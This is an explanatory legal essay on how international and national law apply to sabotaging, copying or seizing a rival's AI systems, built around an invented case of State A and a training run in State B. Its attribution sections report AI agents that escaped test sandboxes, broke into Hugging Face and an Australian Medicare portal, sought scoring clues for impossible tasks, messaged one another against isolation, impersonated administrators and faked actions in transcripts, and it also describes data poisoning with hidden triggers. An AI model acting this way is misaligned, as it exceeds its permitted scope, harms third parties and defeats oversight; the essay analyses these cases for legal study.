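# Rules against sabotaging or seizing a rival's AI systems

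## The acts, the actors and the questions to ask in order

States and companies that compete over artificial intelligence mostly try to build better systems than their rivals, but they can also try to stop a rival from building its own. A government might tamper with the data used to train a foreign company's model, copy the model, shut down or bomb the building that houses the computers, or impound a shipment of chips. No treaty deals specifically with such acts, so anyone judging one must apply rules that states made for other purposes: the United Nations Charter of 1945, the unwritten law on how states treat one another, the law of war, treaties on computer crime and foreign investment, and the ordinary criminal and commercial law of the countries involved.

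A coercive act here means any act that damages, disables, takes or blocks a rival's AI system without the rival's consent, whether or not the act is lawful. Sabotage means deliberately damaging or degrading a rival's training run, model, data, chips or data centre. Seizure means taking control of a model, hardware, data or a company, by law or by force. The legal question became pressing in 2025, when proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) claimed that states will deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates and defends this claim.

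### What a rival can attack or take

A large AI model is a long list of numbers, called weights, and whoever has a copy of the weights can run the model. Developers produce the weights in a training run, which passes data through thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) for weeks or months and adjusts the weights a little at each step. Training Meta's Llama 3, which has 405 billion weights, took 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, finds that training time for the largest language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and estimates that runs longer than roughly nine months stop making economic sense.

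Merely stopping a run does its owner limited damage. Hardware breaks so often that developers regularly save a complete copy of the run, called a checkpoint, and restart from the latest one. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure about every 18 minutes on a cluster of that size at Meta. Restarting took up to 10 minutes with the usual method, and a new method cut the stall to 3. At ByteDance, Wan and colleagues kept a three-month run on 9,600 chips productive 97 percent of the time. On a much smaller cluster of 504 chips, *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) examined 23 runs that broke off abnormally and found an average loss of 0.98 hours of training. Engineers had planned for all of these faults, however. If a saboteur also destroyed the checkpoints, the company would lose all its progress since the start of the run.

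A run that goes wrong without stopping is harder to fix. Salpekar and colleagues describe 37 interruptions from numerical errors and silently corrupted calculations, which engineers traced to seven machines. Finding the causes took from several hours to several days. Those errors were accidental, and data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data so that the model works badly or has a hidden flaw, can go undetected far longer. Kurosaki's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026) notes that a poisoned model may behave normally until a particular trigger appears, so that nobody can demonstrate the damage for months or years. Saved copies are then less useful, because the owner has to work out which of them predate the corruption.

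Exfiltration, the copying of weights or data out of their owner's systems without permission, has almost the opposite effects. The owner loses no training time and the model works as before. But nobody can recall the copy, and whoever holds it can run the model and, as Kurosaki points out, remove its safeguards.

When a company loses hardware, the main loss is the time it takes to replace it. eTeknix's *New NVIDIA B300 Chip Orders Face Up to 40-Week Delays* gives a wait of 26 to 40 weeks for new orders of one of Nvidia's main AI chips. That figure is second-hand, from unnamed supply-chain sources in Taiwan, but it is consistent with Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, which allows about half a year for buying chips in bulk, one to two years for building a data centre and two to three for a very large one. At the biggest American sites, getting from first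 construction work to one gigawatt of power takes 1 to 3.6 years, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. A company whose building survived would wait less, because Epoch AI assumes in its dataset on construction times that fitting out a finished shell with racks and networking takes about 150 days.

The electricity supply can take longer to replace than the building. IEA's *Rising component prices and supply chain pressures* reports a survey in which large power transformers took up to four years to procure, twice as long as in 2021, and The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* now gives three to five years for the largest units. This equipment is also hard to hide or move. One site that Amazon runs for the AI developer Anthropic holds the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws an estimated 751 megawatts, according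 to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) recounts that Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026.

A company itself can also be a target. Clancy and Naugle count skilled workers, along with chips, electricity, water and data, among the resources that a rival can degrade. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists coercion of staff alongside weight theft, sabotage of infrastructure and attacks on the supply chain. A government with power over the company can also nationalise it, force its sale or install new managers. The government then gets the models, data, chips and contracts together, although the engineers may leave.

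### An invented case: State A and day 60

State A learns that a company in State B is on day 60 of a 120-day training run. A's government fears that the finished model would give B a military lead that A could never close. The two states are at peace, and both belong to the United Nations. The company is private but counts B's armed forces among its customers. Nobody in A knows what they would do with this model, or whether it will be as capable as A fears. The run takes place in a single data centre on B's territory. More chips ordered by the company are in a port in A, awaiting onward shipment.

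A's officials put five options to their government:

- **Corrupt the data.** The run may still finish on day 120, with a hidden flaw in the model. If the company's engineers notice, they go back to an earlier copy and lose the days since.
- **Copy the weights.** A gets a half-trained model, and the company loses no time at all.
- **Disable the site remotely.** If the machines and the saved copies survive, the company may lose hours or days. If the copies are gone, it loses 60 days of work, and if the hardware is ruined it also has to wait for replacements.
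- **Bomb the site.** Rebuilding takes a year or more, and people may die. A company with a saved copy elsewhere could still try to finish the run on rented chips.
- **Seize the chips in A's port.** The present run goes on, since it uses chips already installed. The company's next run may slip by half a year or more.

None of the five acts is certain to prevent the model. This matters legally as well as strategically, because several of the legal tests depend on whether an act was necessary and proportionate to the danger.

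### Where the rules come from

A treaty is a written agreement that binds only the states that have joined it. The UN Charter, for example, has 193 members and so binds nearly every state. Customary law is unwritten and arises when states consistently follow a practice because they believe the law requires it, a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*. Kurosaki stresses that custom does not come from a majority vote, and that the practice of states whose interests are specially affected carries particular weight. A breach does not by itself abolish a customary rule. The rule still stands if a state hacks a rival and denies it, but it begins to weaken if the state claims a right to hack.

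A non-binding norm is a standard that states have agreed to follow without making it law, such as the norms for conduct in cyberspace that UN members endorsed in 2015. A state that ignores one faces political consequences, but other states have no legal claim against it unless its conduct also breaks a treaty or customary international law.

Even if A has clearly broken the law, B may have no court that can hear its claim, because international courts depend on states' consent. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, can decide a case only if both states have accepted its authority, whether in a treaty, by a general declaration or for that one dispute.

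### Who acts against whom

When one state sabotages another state's own AI project, international law applies directly, and the injured state brings the claim, through diplomacy or before a court with jurisdiction. Most writing on AI deterrence is about this case. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes an escalation ladder that starts with cyberattacks and model poisoning and ends with destroying data centres or chip supply chains.

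The invented case is different because the target belongs to a private company. The rules on force, intervention and sovereignty protect states, so A owes those duties to B, and B would bring any complaint of a breach. B may also take up the company's loss as its own claim, which lawyers call diplomatic protection, though usually only after the company has tried A's courts. The company itself can sue in A under A's law, or in B, where A's immunity as a foreign state will often defeat the suit. If it has an investment in A that a treaty protects, it may be able to take A to arbitration. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* observes that states remain the main subjects of the law in war too, no matter how much of the damage falls on industry. It is uncertain how firmly a home state would support its developers. Gekker and colleagues note that the United States has made no clear commitment to protect privately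 owned frontier systems and has not stated what consequences an attack on them would have.

When one developer attacks another's AI systems, national law is mainly what applies. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges, and the injured company can sue for damages or ask a court to order the other to stop. The Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, obliges its parties to criminalize certain acts, including illegal access to computers, data interference and system interference. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), from a company that sells security products, treats hijacking an AI system's goals as an example of all three. That reading is plausible, but a prosecutor still has to show that the facts meet the terms of the national statute. International law also applies if a state directed the attacking developer.

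An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own with tools such as a web browser, can also act without anyone's order. In July 2026, for example, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. Software is not a legal person, so nobody can sue or prosecute it, and it cannot breach a treaty. Any claim must be against the people, the company or the state that built the agent, operated it or failed to restrain it, and the body of law that applies depends on which of them the claim is against.

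### The order of questions

In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, the American lawyers Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen provide a partial model for ordering the questions. They consider whether the United States could lawfully sabotage the data behind China's AI development. They ask first whether the operation would amount to force, then whether an exception would permit it, and finally whether it would be a prohibited intervention. They conclude that a carefully designed operation might not break any rule. Many states would disagree, because they regard any unauthorised entry into systems on their territory as unlawful. The sequence is useful whichever view is right, but it assumes that the actor is known and the states are at peace. A full inquiry has to check both assumptions and then ask what the victim may do.

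1. **Who acted, and does a state answer for it?** This is attribution. If B's site fails on day 61, B does not yet know whether it is dealing with A, a competitor, a criminal or a faulty cable. Retaliation against the wrong state would itself be unlawful.

2. **Did the act take place in peace or in war?** During an armed conflict the law of armed conflict governs each attack, regardless of which side was entitled to use force, as a legal analysis in Just Security explains. A first strike can itself start the conflict. A would then have to defend a bombing twice, once as a resort to force and once as an attack on that particular building.

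3. **Which threshold did the act cross?** The lowest is disputed: on the view known as sovereignty as a rule, an unauthorised intrusion into systems on another state's territory can by itself break international law. Prohibited intervention requires coercion of another state in matters that international law leaves it free to decide. A use of force, which Article 2(4) of the Charter bans, is commonly judged by its scale and effects. An armed attack is the graver form of force that permits self-defence under Article 51.

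4. **Does anything justify it?** For force, Corn and Jensen recognise only the consent of the affected state, authorisation by the UN Security Council, and self-defence against an actual or imminent armed attack. For lesser acts a state may invoke an earlier wrong by the other side or, in narrow conditions, plead necessity in the face of a grave and imminent peril. A's fear of the model belongs here. It does not make a bombing any less a use of force.

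5. **What may the injured state do in return?** It may always resort to retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful response such as expelling diplomats. A countermeasure, which is an otherwise unlawful act short of force meant to make a wrongdoing state comply, requires a prior breach by the state at which it is aimed. Force in return requires an armed attack.

6. **Did either side have to try to settle the dispute first?** Article 33 of the Charter obliges states to seek a peaceful solution to any dispute that is likely to endanger international peace, and particular treaties may require negotiation or arbitration before anything else. A has 60 days before the run ends, and B, once its site has gone dark, may feel that it has a good deal less.

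## Finding out who acted, and whether a state answers for it

If the site in State B goes offline on day 61, B's investigators must find out which machine the intrusion came from, which person or organisation was operating it, and which state, if any, is legally responsible for that operator. Tracing the intrusion to a server in A's capital proves little about whether A is responsible, since a criminal in a third country may have rented the server, or a company in A may have acted without its government's knowledge. Engineers can often trace the machine, but they usually need other evidence to identify the operator, such as payment records, intercepted messages or an admission. Whether a state is responsible for the operator is then a question of law.

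Two break-ins in 2026 show how hard it can be to find the operator. In both, AI agents that OpenAI was testing entered other people's systems without being told to, and the victims learned who was behind it because OpenAI contacted them.

### Hugging Face, July 2026

In its technical report of August 26, OpenAI says it was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could break into software, with some of the models' safeguards switched off. From July 8, agents running on these models got out of their closed test environment and onto the internet. Between July 11 and July 13 they compromised part of Hugging Face's systems, ran their own commands on 41 of its server processes and downloaded four private code repositories.

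Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reports that the company had informed the police and had reconstructed the intrusion into its systems from more than 17,000 recorded events, separating real damage from decoys. The company could tell that an autonomous agent system had carried out the intrusion, but not which model powered the system or whose system it was. On July 20, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still did not name an operator.

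OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later a monitoring alert led OpenAI's staff to one of their own test runs. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in. In its own investigation, it had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. The server's name alone would have been weak evidence, because an intruder might have hijacked OpenAI's machine just as these agents hijacked other people's accounts. The identification was convincing because the records OpenAI volunteered matched Hugging Face's.

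The best evidence that no human ordered the attack comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three investigators, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents, meant to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks, and they went to Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the test was scored. The agents' instructions limited them to one intended weakness in a practice target, and they recognised in their reasoning that going to Hugging Face was out of scope.

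A court would still question this evidence. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on the questions to investigate, most of which were close to ones METR had published earlier, but OpenAI set the dates and could strike out non-public information. About 7 percent of the transcripts contain actions the agents faked, although the fakes the investigators found were small and easy to spot. There was too much material for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, did much of the analysis.

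### Medicare, June to September 2026

The victim of the other break-in did not notice it. An OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when, on June 18 US time, it got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent had first tried another health agency and failed. In the portal, it read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

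OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12. The company emailed the government on September 10, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff at the agency that runs the portal opened the email the next afternoon and confirmed the weakness on September 15. The prime minister's office learned of the incident on September 19. The email came 84 days after the break-in, counting from the American date of the break-in to the Australian date of the email, or 83 days in a single time zone.

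At a parliamentary hearing on October 6, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that the company had wanted to understand more facts before telling anyone. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email. Australia had no suspect for 83 days because it did not know about the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed it.

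### Other break-ins, and how they could have looked

OpenAI's agents also got into data on at least five Australian government websites, and by October the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide, Information Age reports. Later that month, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported further cases involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them critical but had taken months to discover or disclose them. According to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026), OpenAI's agents also interacted in unplanned ways with US Securities and Exchange Commission sites and Census Bureau data, though the company did not consider these incidents breaches. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. One model had published a malicious software package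 that ran on 15 systems, Anadolu Agency reported.

An investigator without the developer's help could have taken any of these for the work of a foreign intelligence service. At Hugging Face, hundreds of agents worked through a weekend, used previously unknown flaws, hid behind other people's accounts and took credentials and private code. They sent each other assignments, vetoes and appeals to sacrifice one's own task for the group, which anyone intercepting them could have mistaken for the messages of a staffed unit with human commanders. In Australia, a system belonging to a foreign company with military contracts searched two health agencies and left a file on a government server. Spreading a malicious software package to strangers' machines is also a familiar espionage technique. The Medicare case was between allies and ended in an apology, but A and B would be much quicker to suspect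 each other.

Some operators plant clues that point to another party, which is known as a false flag operation. When malicious software disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, it contained traces that resembled North Korean code, but American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers. Names are even easier to fake than code. Fortune (2026) describes a little-used German programming wiki that AI agents took over as a message board for about two months. Roughly half of their accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. OpenAI confirmed to the press that the names were accurate, but anyone could have registered them. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cites findings that the same agents may have impersonated the site's administrators and used anonymity tools.

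The year's incidents would also give A an excuse if it did disable B's site. A could claim that a private developer's test had gone out of control, and B could not dismiss the claim as absurd.

### When a state is responsible for the operator

The usual tests come from the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as a statement of customary law.

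A state answers for its organs under Article 4, including its ministries, armed forces, police and intelligence services. If officers of A's cyber command disable B's site, the act is A's, and under Article 7 it remains A's even if they exceeded their orders. A private developer is not an organ just because the government is a big customer, or even its owner. The International Court of Justice would treat it as one only if it depended on the state so completely that it was merely the state's instrument.

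Article 5 covers private bodies that use public powers given to them by law. The Commission's example is a security firm that guards prisoners. A developer would fall under this article if A's law empowered it to carry out cyber operations against foreign targets, and only while it was doing so. Selling a chatbot to a ministry would not bring it under the article, because that is ordinary commerce.

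Government contracts matter most under Article 8, which covers private actors who carry out an act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI's contract with the US Defense Department is worth up to $200 million and that Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and several others have their own deals. These contracts do not make the companies' break-ins acts of the United States. In its *Nicaragua* judgment of 1986, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels, but did not attribute their abuses to it because the evidence did not show that it had effective control of the operations in which they occurred. In 1999 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a looser test, overall control, for organised armed groups, but in 2007 the Court declined to adopt it for state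 responsibility.

Regulatory power over a company does not meet either test. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in June the White House barred Anthropic from releasing its models to non-US citizens, and later told OpenAI to pause the release of more powerful ones. A government that can stop a release has great influence over the firm, but that does not mean it directs what the firm's agents do in a particular operation. B would have a case under Article 8 if it could show that A's officials had asked the developer to stop the training run, or that they had picked the target and could call off the operation.

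Finally, under Article 11, a state is responsible for private conduct that it later acknowledges and adopts as its own. When militants occupied the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and decided to prolong it, and the Court held that this made the occupation an act of Iran. Praise alone is not enough. But if a private group in A disables B's site, and A's government declares the outage its policy and protects the group while the group keeps the site down, A has probably adopted the attack.

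### An agent that nobody ordered to attack

None of these tests mentions software that chooses its own targets. The answer depends on who was running it.

If a company runs an agent for its own purposes, no state is responsible for what the agent does unless the state adopts that conduct as its own. The Hugging Face break-in is an example of this kind of case. OpenAI describes the tests as routine and the agents' actions as unintended. National law governs the company's own liability.

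If a state organ runs the agent, the state is very likely responsible. Nuno Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity at Leeds Beckett University, relies on Article 7. He reasons that if a state is responsible for soldiers who ignore their instructions, it is also responsible for software that does something unexpected. Article 7 doesn't fit perfectly, because it concerns people and bodies that hold authority, and an agent holds none. A simpler argument can also support the same result, which is that officials decided to release the agent and that decision was the state's own act.

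Marques also argues that states should answer for whatever harm was reasonably foreseeable when they deployed such a system, especially without adequate testing or supervision. In his view, an enemy's tampering with the agent relieves the state of responsibility only if the method was unprecedented. He presents this as where the law is heading, and it is not yet settled. Some rules depend on what the state intended, and it is disputed whether unintended damage can be a use of force.

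Under a foreseeability test, a military laboratory with the history OpenAI had in July could hardly call the next escape unforeseeable. OpenAI's agents had been passing unauthorised messages to one another since May, and some had reached the internet by May 26. On June 27 an alert led staff to the same kind of test that later produced the attack, and the on-call staff advised that it didn't need to stop. After a more serious compromise, OpenAI took the affected system offline on July 5, then resumed cyber tests on July 7. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings.

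Contractors are the difficult case. Suppose A hires a developer to follow B's progress from public sources, and the developer's AI agent breaks into B's site and ruins the run. According to the Commission's commentary on Article 8, a state that gives lawful instructions to private parties does not generally bear the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully. The state is responsible, however, if it had effective control of the operation. A could therefore escape responsibility by giving innocent instructions and supervising loosely, which is a bad incentive when the contractor's agent can improvise. Drafters of a new rule should consider making the state responsible for every agent that works on its behalf.

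### The duty of the state where the attack began

B may still have a claim even if it cannot show that A was behind the operator. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949 it found Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had given no warning. The Court held that a state may not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states.

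Lawyers call this duty due diligence. In the usual version for cyberspace, a state that knows, or should know, that someone is using its territory for an operation that seriously harms another state's rights must take feasible steps to end it. A state that takes those steps has complied even if they fail. If it does not take them, it is responsible for its own inaction, which is a lesser wrong than the attack itself and justifies a smaller response.

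States disagree about whether the duty binds them online. Germany, Japan and the Netherlands accept that it does. Britain, Israel and New Zealand have questioned whether there is enough state practice to support a binding rule for cyberspace. The 2015 UN norms include the idea only as a voluntary standard. If A sides with the sceptics, B's claim over A's inaction may fail regardless of the facts.

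The Medicare case would be weak even among states that accept the duty. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the breach in August, so the US government can hardly have known of it in June. Reading some program files is also probably not serious harm. The next case may be stronger because the US government now knows that agents can escape during testing, although a general awareness of the risk may not count as knowledge of a particular operation. The duty did not arise between OpenAI and Hugging Face because both are American companies.

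B also has to prove that the act caused the loss. Marques divides this into a factual test, whether the harm would have happened anyway, and a legal one, whether the link is direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility. The factual test is unusually hard to meet for a training run. The Meta cluster that Salpekar and colleagues described had a failure about every 18 minutes, so a crash ten minutes after an intrusion may be a coincidence. Poisoned data makes the test even harder to meet, because B has no untouched copy of the same run to compare with the finished model. If that model performs poorly, bad design decisions could also be the cause.

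Proving that an omission caused harm is a further problem, though the Court has required such proof only for compensation, not to establish a breach. In the *Bosnian Genocide* case of 2007, it held that Serbia had violated its duty to prevent genocide at Srebrenica, without requiring proof that Serbia could have stopped the killings. It awarded no compensation because Bosnia had not shown that action by Serbia would have averted them. If B sued A for failing to restrain a private saboteur, B might similarly win a declaration of breach but no money.

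### How much proof, and who gets to see it

International law has no single standard of proof. The International Court of Justice requires stronger evidence for graver accusations, and in the *Bosnian Genocide* case it required evidence that was fully conclusive. Its 2003 *Oil Platforms* judgment concerned United States attacks on Iranian oil installations after a mine damaged an American warship. Searchers had found other mines in the area with serial numbers that matched Iranian stock, but the Court considered the evidence suggestive, not conclusive. An OpenAI server name in a victim's logs is about as strong as those serial numbers. The Court is more willing to accept inferences from circumstantial facts when the other side controls the territory where the evidence lies, as it did in the *Corfu Channel* case about Albania's knowledge of mines in its waters.

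Most accusations never reach a court, and governments decide for themselves how sure they need to be, at their own risk. If B expels A's diplomats over an outage that a criminal caused, it has been unfair but has broken no law. If it takes a countermeasure against A, the act will generally be unlawful even if the mistake was honest. A mistaken armed response could start a war. B therefore needs much stronger evidence for some responses than for others, and it may have to settle for the mildest while its engineers are still investigating.

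B also need not show anyone its evidence. UN experts agreed in 2015 that states should substantiate their accusations, but Britain and the United States maintain that no rule obliges them to publish the proof. If B learned from intercepted messages that A's officers gave the order, publishing those messages would show A which channel to close. B may also have the information from an ally that has not agreed to its release. In *Corfu Channel* Britain refused to hand over certain naval orders, citing secrecy, and the Court drew no conclusion against it. The Court cannot, however, rely on proof that only one side has seen, so a state that keeps its best evidence secret may lose even if its accusation is true.

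Developers also have secrets. OpenAI cited intellectual property in allowing Wijk and colleagues to publish only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, and it did not let them question the research model that had led the attack. The investigators accepted these limits and considered the company forthcoming. A developer in A that had sabotaged B's run on its government's orders would hold the same kinds of records, and A's government could forbid it to release any of them.

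## Judging covert interference in peacetime

State A could carry out three of its options without breaking any machines in State B: corrupting the training data, copying the weights, and disabling the site remotely. Even if B can prove that A did it, B still has to say which rule A broke. Unless a treaty between them covers the matter, the main candidates are sovereignty and the ban on intervention. States agree that both apply to computer operations, but disagree about how much interference breaches them.

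### Whether entry alone is a breach

In 2013 a UN group of government experts accepted that sovereignty, and the norms and principles that flow from it, apply to states' use of information technology, according to UNIDIR's *Unpacking the UN OEWG on ICT in the Context of International Security* (2026). The experts did not settle whether violating sovereignty is a wrong in itself. Some governments treat sovereignty only as the source of narrower rules, such as the ban on intervention.

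The African Union, with 55 members, takes the strictest view. Kurosaki quotes its common position, under which "any unauthorized access by a State" to computer infrastructure on foreign territory is unlawful, even if it does no harm. France took a similar position in 2019 and also objected to other states causing effects on French territory by digital means. A 2024 Austrian paper, published after a large cyberattack on the country's foreign ministry, applies the same reasoning to industrial espionage.

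The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) sets a higher threshold. A group of lawyers wrote it at the invitation of a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia. It is not binding, but governments often cite it. In the lawyers' view, an intrusion violates sovereignty if it causes physical damage or loss of functionality, or if it interferes with inherently governmental functions such as elections or national defence. They agreed that having to repair or replace physical parts is enough, but disagreed about intrusions that only alter or delete data. Kurosaki lists most Western states and Japan as supporters of this higher threshold. Japan's 2021 paper gives damage or loss of functionality at critical infrastructure as an example of a possible violation.

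Britain does not accept that a separate rule exists yet. Its attorney general said so in 2018, and the government has held that position since. Kurosaki argues that Britain takes this position because its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, enters foreign networks without damaging them, which a rule against unauthorised access would make unlawful. The United States has not committed itself. In 2021 it accepted that a cyber operation without the other state's consent may violate international law "in certain circumstances", but it did not say which.

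Governments could update these positions at a UN debate on July 22, 2026. According to the unofficial, machine-generated transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), Britain pointed to its published statements on prohibited intervention, countermeasures, force and armed conflict, but did not mention sovereignty. France supported an EU statement that lists sovereignty among the applicable principles and rules, but also joined 32 other states in listing sovereignty and intervention among the topics that need more discussion. Japan spoke about state responsibility and attacks on critical infrastructure without proposing a threshold. Kurosaki still relied on the 2021 paper for the American view that month.

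The African position also looked less uniform than the figure of 55 states suggests. Nigeria, speaking for the African Group, stood by the common position but added that each state keeps the right to express its own view. South Africa said its national position was still developing. Costa Rica, which belongs to neither the African nor the Western group, repeated the Tallinn Manual's list of three kinds of harm almost word for word.

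Older judgments partly support the strict view. In *Nicaragua* the International Court of Justice held that unauthorised American flights over Nicaragua violated its sovereignty. In *Corfu Channel* it found that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping Albanian waters for mines without permission, although Britain wanted only to collect evidence. The Court did not require damage in either case. But ships and aircraft had physically entered the territory, whereas A's officers can work entirely from A. Israel warned in the July debate against assuming that rules from physical domains apply to computers in the same way. B could answer that the machines A's officers are operating are located in B.

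### Sovereignty and the three acts

The two approaches disagree most clearly about copying the weights. In the African Union's view, A breaks the law when it enters the company's system. Under the Tallinn criteria it probably does not, because the site works as before and a private company's training run is not a governmental function. Kurosaki mentions a compromise proposed by the scholar Luke Chircop, which requires only that the harm be more than trivial, and argues that US export controls on weights showed that losing them is not trivial. The United States withdrew those controls in May 2025, which weakens the evidence.

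B's claim also depends on where the servers are. If the company keeps its weights in a data centre in a third state, A's intrusion violates that state's sovereignty, and B may have no sovereignty claim of its own.

Data poisoning fits the Tallinn criteria badly. Kurosaki acknowledges that a supporter of those criteria could argue that a model with a hidden flaw has already lost functionality, but B would have trouble proving this before the flaw appears. Kurosaki therefore prefers a rule against unauthorised access, which A would break at the moment of intrusion. This rule works only if there is an intrusion, and companies collect much of their training data from public sources. If A corrupted public material that B's company then gathered, A may never have entered a system in B. France's reference to effects on its territory might still cover the act, but the African Union's wording on access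 might not.

Remote disabling is easier to judge if the machines stop working for days or need new parts. If they restart after an hour, the Tallinn Manual gives no agreed answer. The criteria also produce an odd result if A deletes the saved copies of the run but leaves the hardware alone. The company loses 60 days of work, far more than in a short outage, yet every machine still functions. B would have to persuade others that deleting the data counts as a loss of functionality, or that deletion is enough without one.

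### When interference becomes intervention

Every camp accepts the ban on intervention. In *Nicaragua* the Court held that an act breaks the ban only if it uses coercion and concerns a matter that the other state is free to decide for itself, such as its political, economic and social system or its foreign policy. The Court found that the United States had intervened unlawfully by arming and training the contra rebels. It did not find that the United States broke the customary rule by cutting off aid and imposing a trade embargo, though both hurt Nicaragua.

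A has a weak argument that it interfered only with the private company that owns the model, and not with B's decisions, if B's government has chosen to promote AI or to equip its forces with it. A weakens the argument further by stressing the military danger. The Court held in *Nicaragua* that no rule limits a state's armaments unless the state has accepted it, so calling the model a weapon makes it clearer that A is attacking something B was free to acquire.

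Coercion is much harder to show. In its narrow sense, it means forcing a government to do something or give something up. If A secretly corrupts the data, B's government doesn't know anything has happened, and A has made no demand. B's AI policy stays the same while the company builds a defective product. Kurosaki concludes that neither poisoning nor exfiltration falls under Britain's version of the rule, since neither forces a government to change its policy or takes away its freedom to choose one.

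Secrecy alone doesn't settle whether an operation is prohibited intervention. Britain and the United States both regard tampering with another state's election results as prohibited, even though such tampering works best when nobody notices it. In 2022 Britain's attorney general suggested that a disruptive operation may be coercive even if nobody can identify a particular decision it forced the victim to make or abandon. On this wider view, A's operation may be coercive if it deprives B's government of control over something that government had the right to decide.

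B could argue that it has lost control over its own AI programme. The comparison with elections is imperfect, however, because a false vote count replaces a country's choice, whereas poisoning a model spoils the result of B's choice without changing the choice itself. New Zealand told the July meeting that the point at which an operation becomes coercive remains less settled than the rule itself. B would have a much stronger case if A disabled the site and told B to abandon the project. Copying the weights does not take any decision away from B, so B would have to base its complaint on sovereignty.

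The table applies these positions to the invented case. A prohibited intervention is unlawful in every column, whatever a state thinks about sovereignty.

| Act by A | Any unauthorised access (France, African Union) | Damage, lost function or interference with government (*Tallinn Manual 2.0*, Japan) | No separate rule on sovereignty (United Kingdom) | No settled position (United States) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
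| Corrupt the data | Breach if A entered a system in B; less clear if the company collected the corrupted data itself | Disputed, and hard to prove until the flaw appears | Breach only if coercive, which is doubtful when done secretly | Open |
| Copy the weights | Breach | Probably no breach | Probably no breach | Open, though officials have treated similar thefts as ordinary spying |
| Disable the site remotely, without physical damage | Breach | Breach if the loss of function is serious; disputed if only saved copies are gone | Breach if coercive, most clearly if A demands an end to the project | Open, with a stronger claim than for copying |

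### The argument that careful poisoning is lawful

Corn and Jensen defend the most permissive conclusion. In Articles of War's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, they first find that China's AI research is very unlikely to be a use of force or an imminent armed attack, and that in most cases it is not a prohibited intervention either. The United States therefore cannot claim self-defence and can rarely justify acting against that research as a countermeasure. To be lawful, a US operation to poison Chinese data has to break no rule in the first place.

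They think data poisoning could meet that condition. They consider it unlikely to amount to force, and think that whether it is an intervention depends mainly on what the United States intends to achieve. It may be coercive if the aim is to dictate China's actions or to deprive it of a protected prerogative. The data's source and its value to the project at that stage also matter. They find no rule that makes cyber sabotage wrongful in itself, just as they find none against espionage. They are not recommending such an operation, and they note that there is little if any state practice on coercive cyber operations.

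The published summary does not discuss sovereignty as a separate rule. According to its abstract, their full chapter in the Lieber Institute's volume considers sovereignty and reaches the same conclusion. Corn, once the senior lawyer at US Cyber Command, argued in 2017 that sovereignty is a principle, not a standalone rule that a cyber operation can violate. Anyone who shares that view can accept the conclusion, but the African Union cannot, because it treats sovereignty as a rule.

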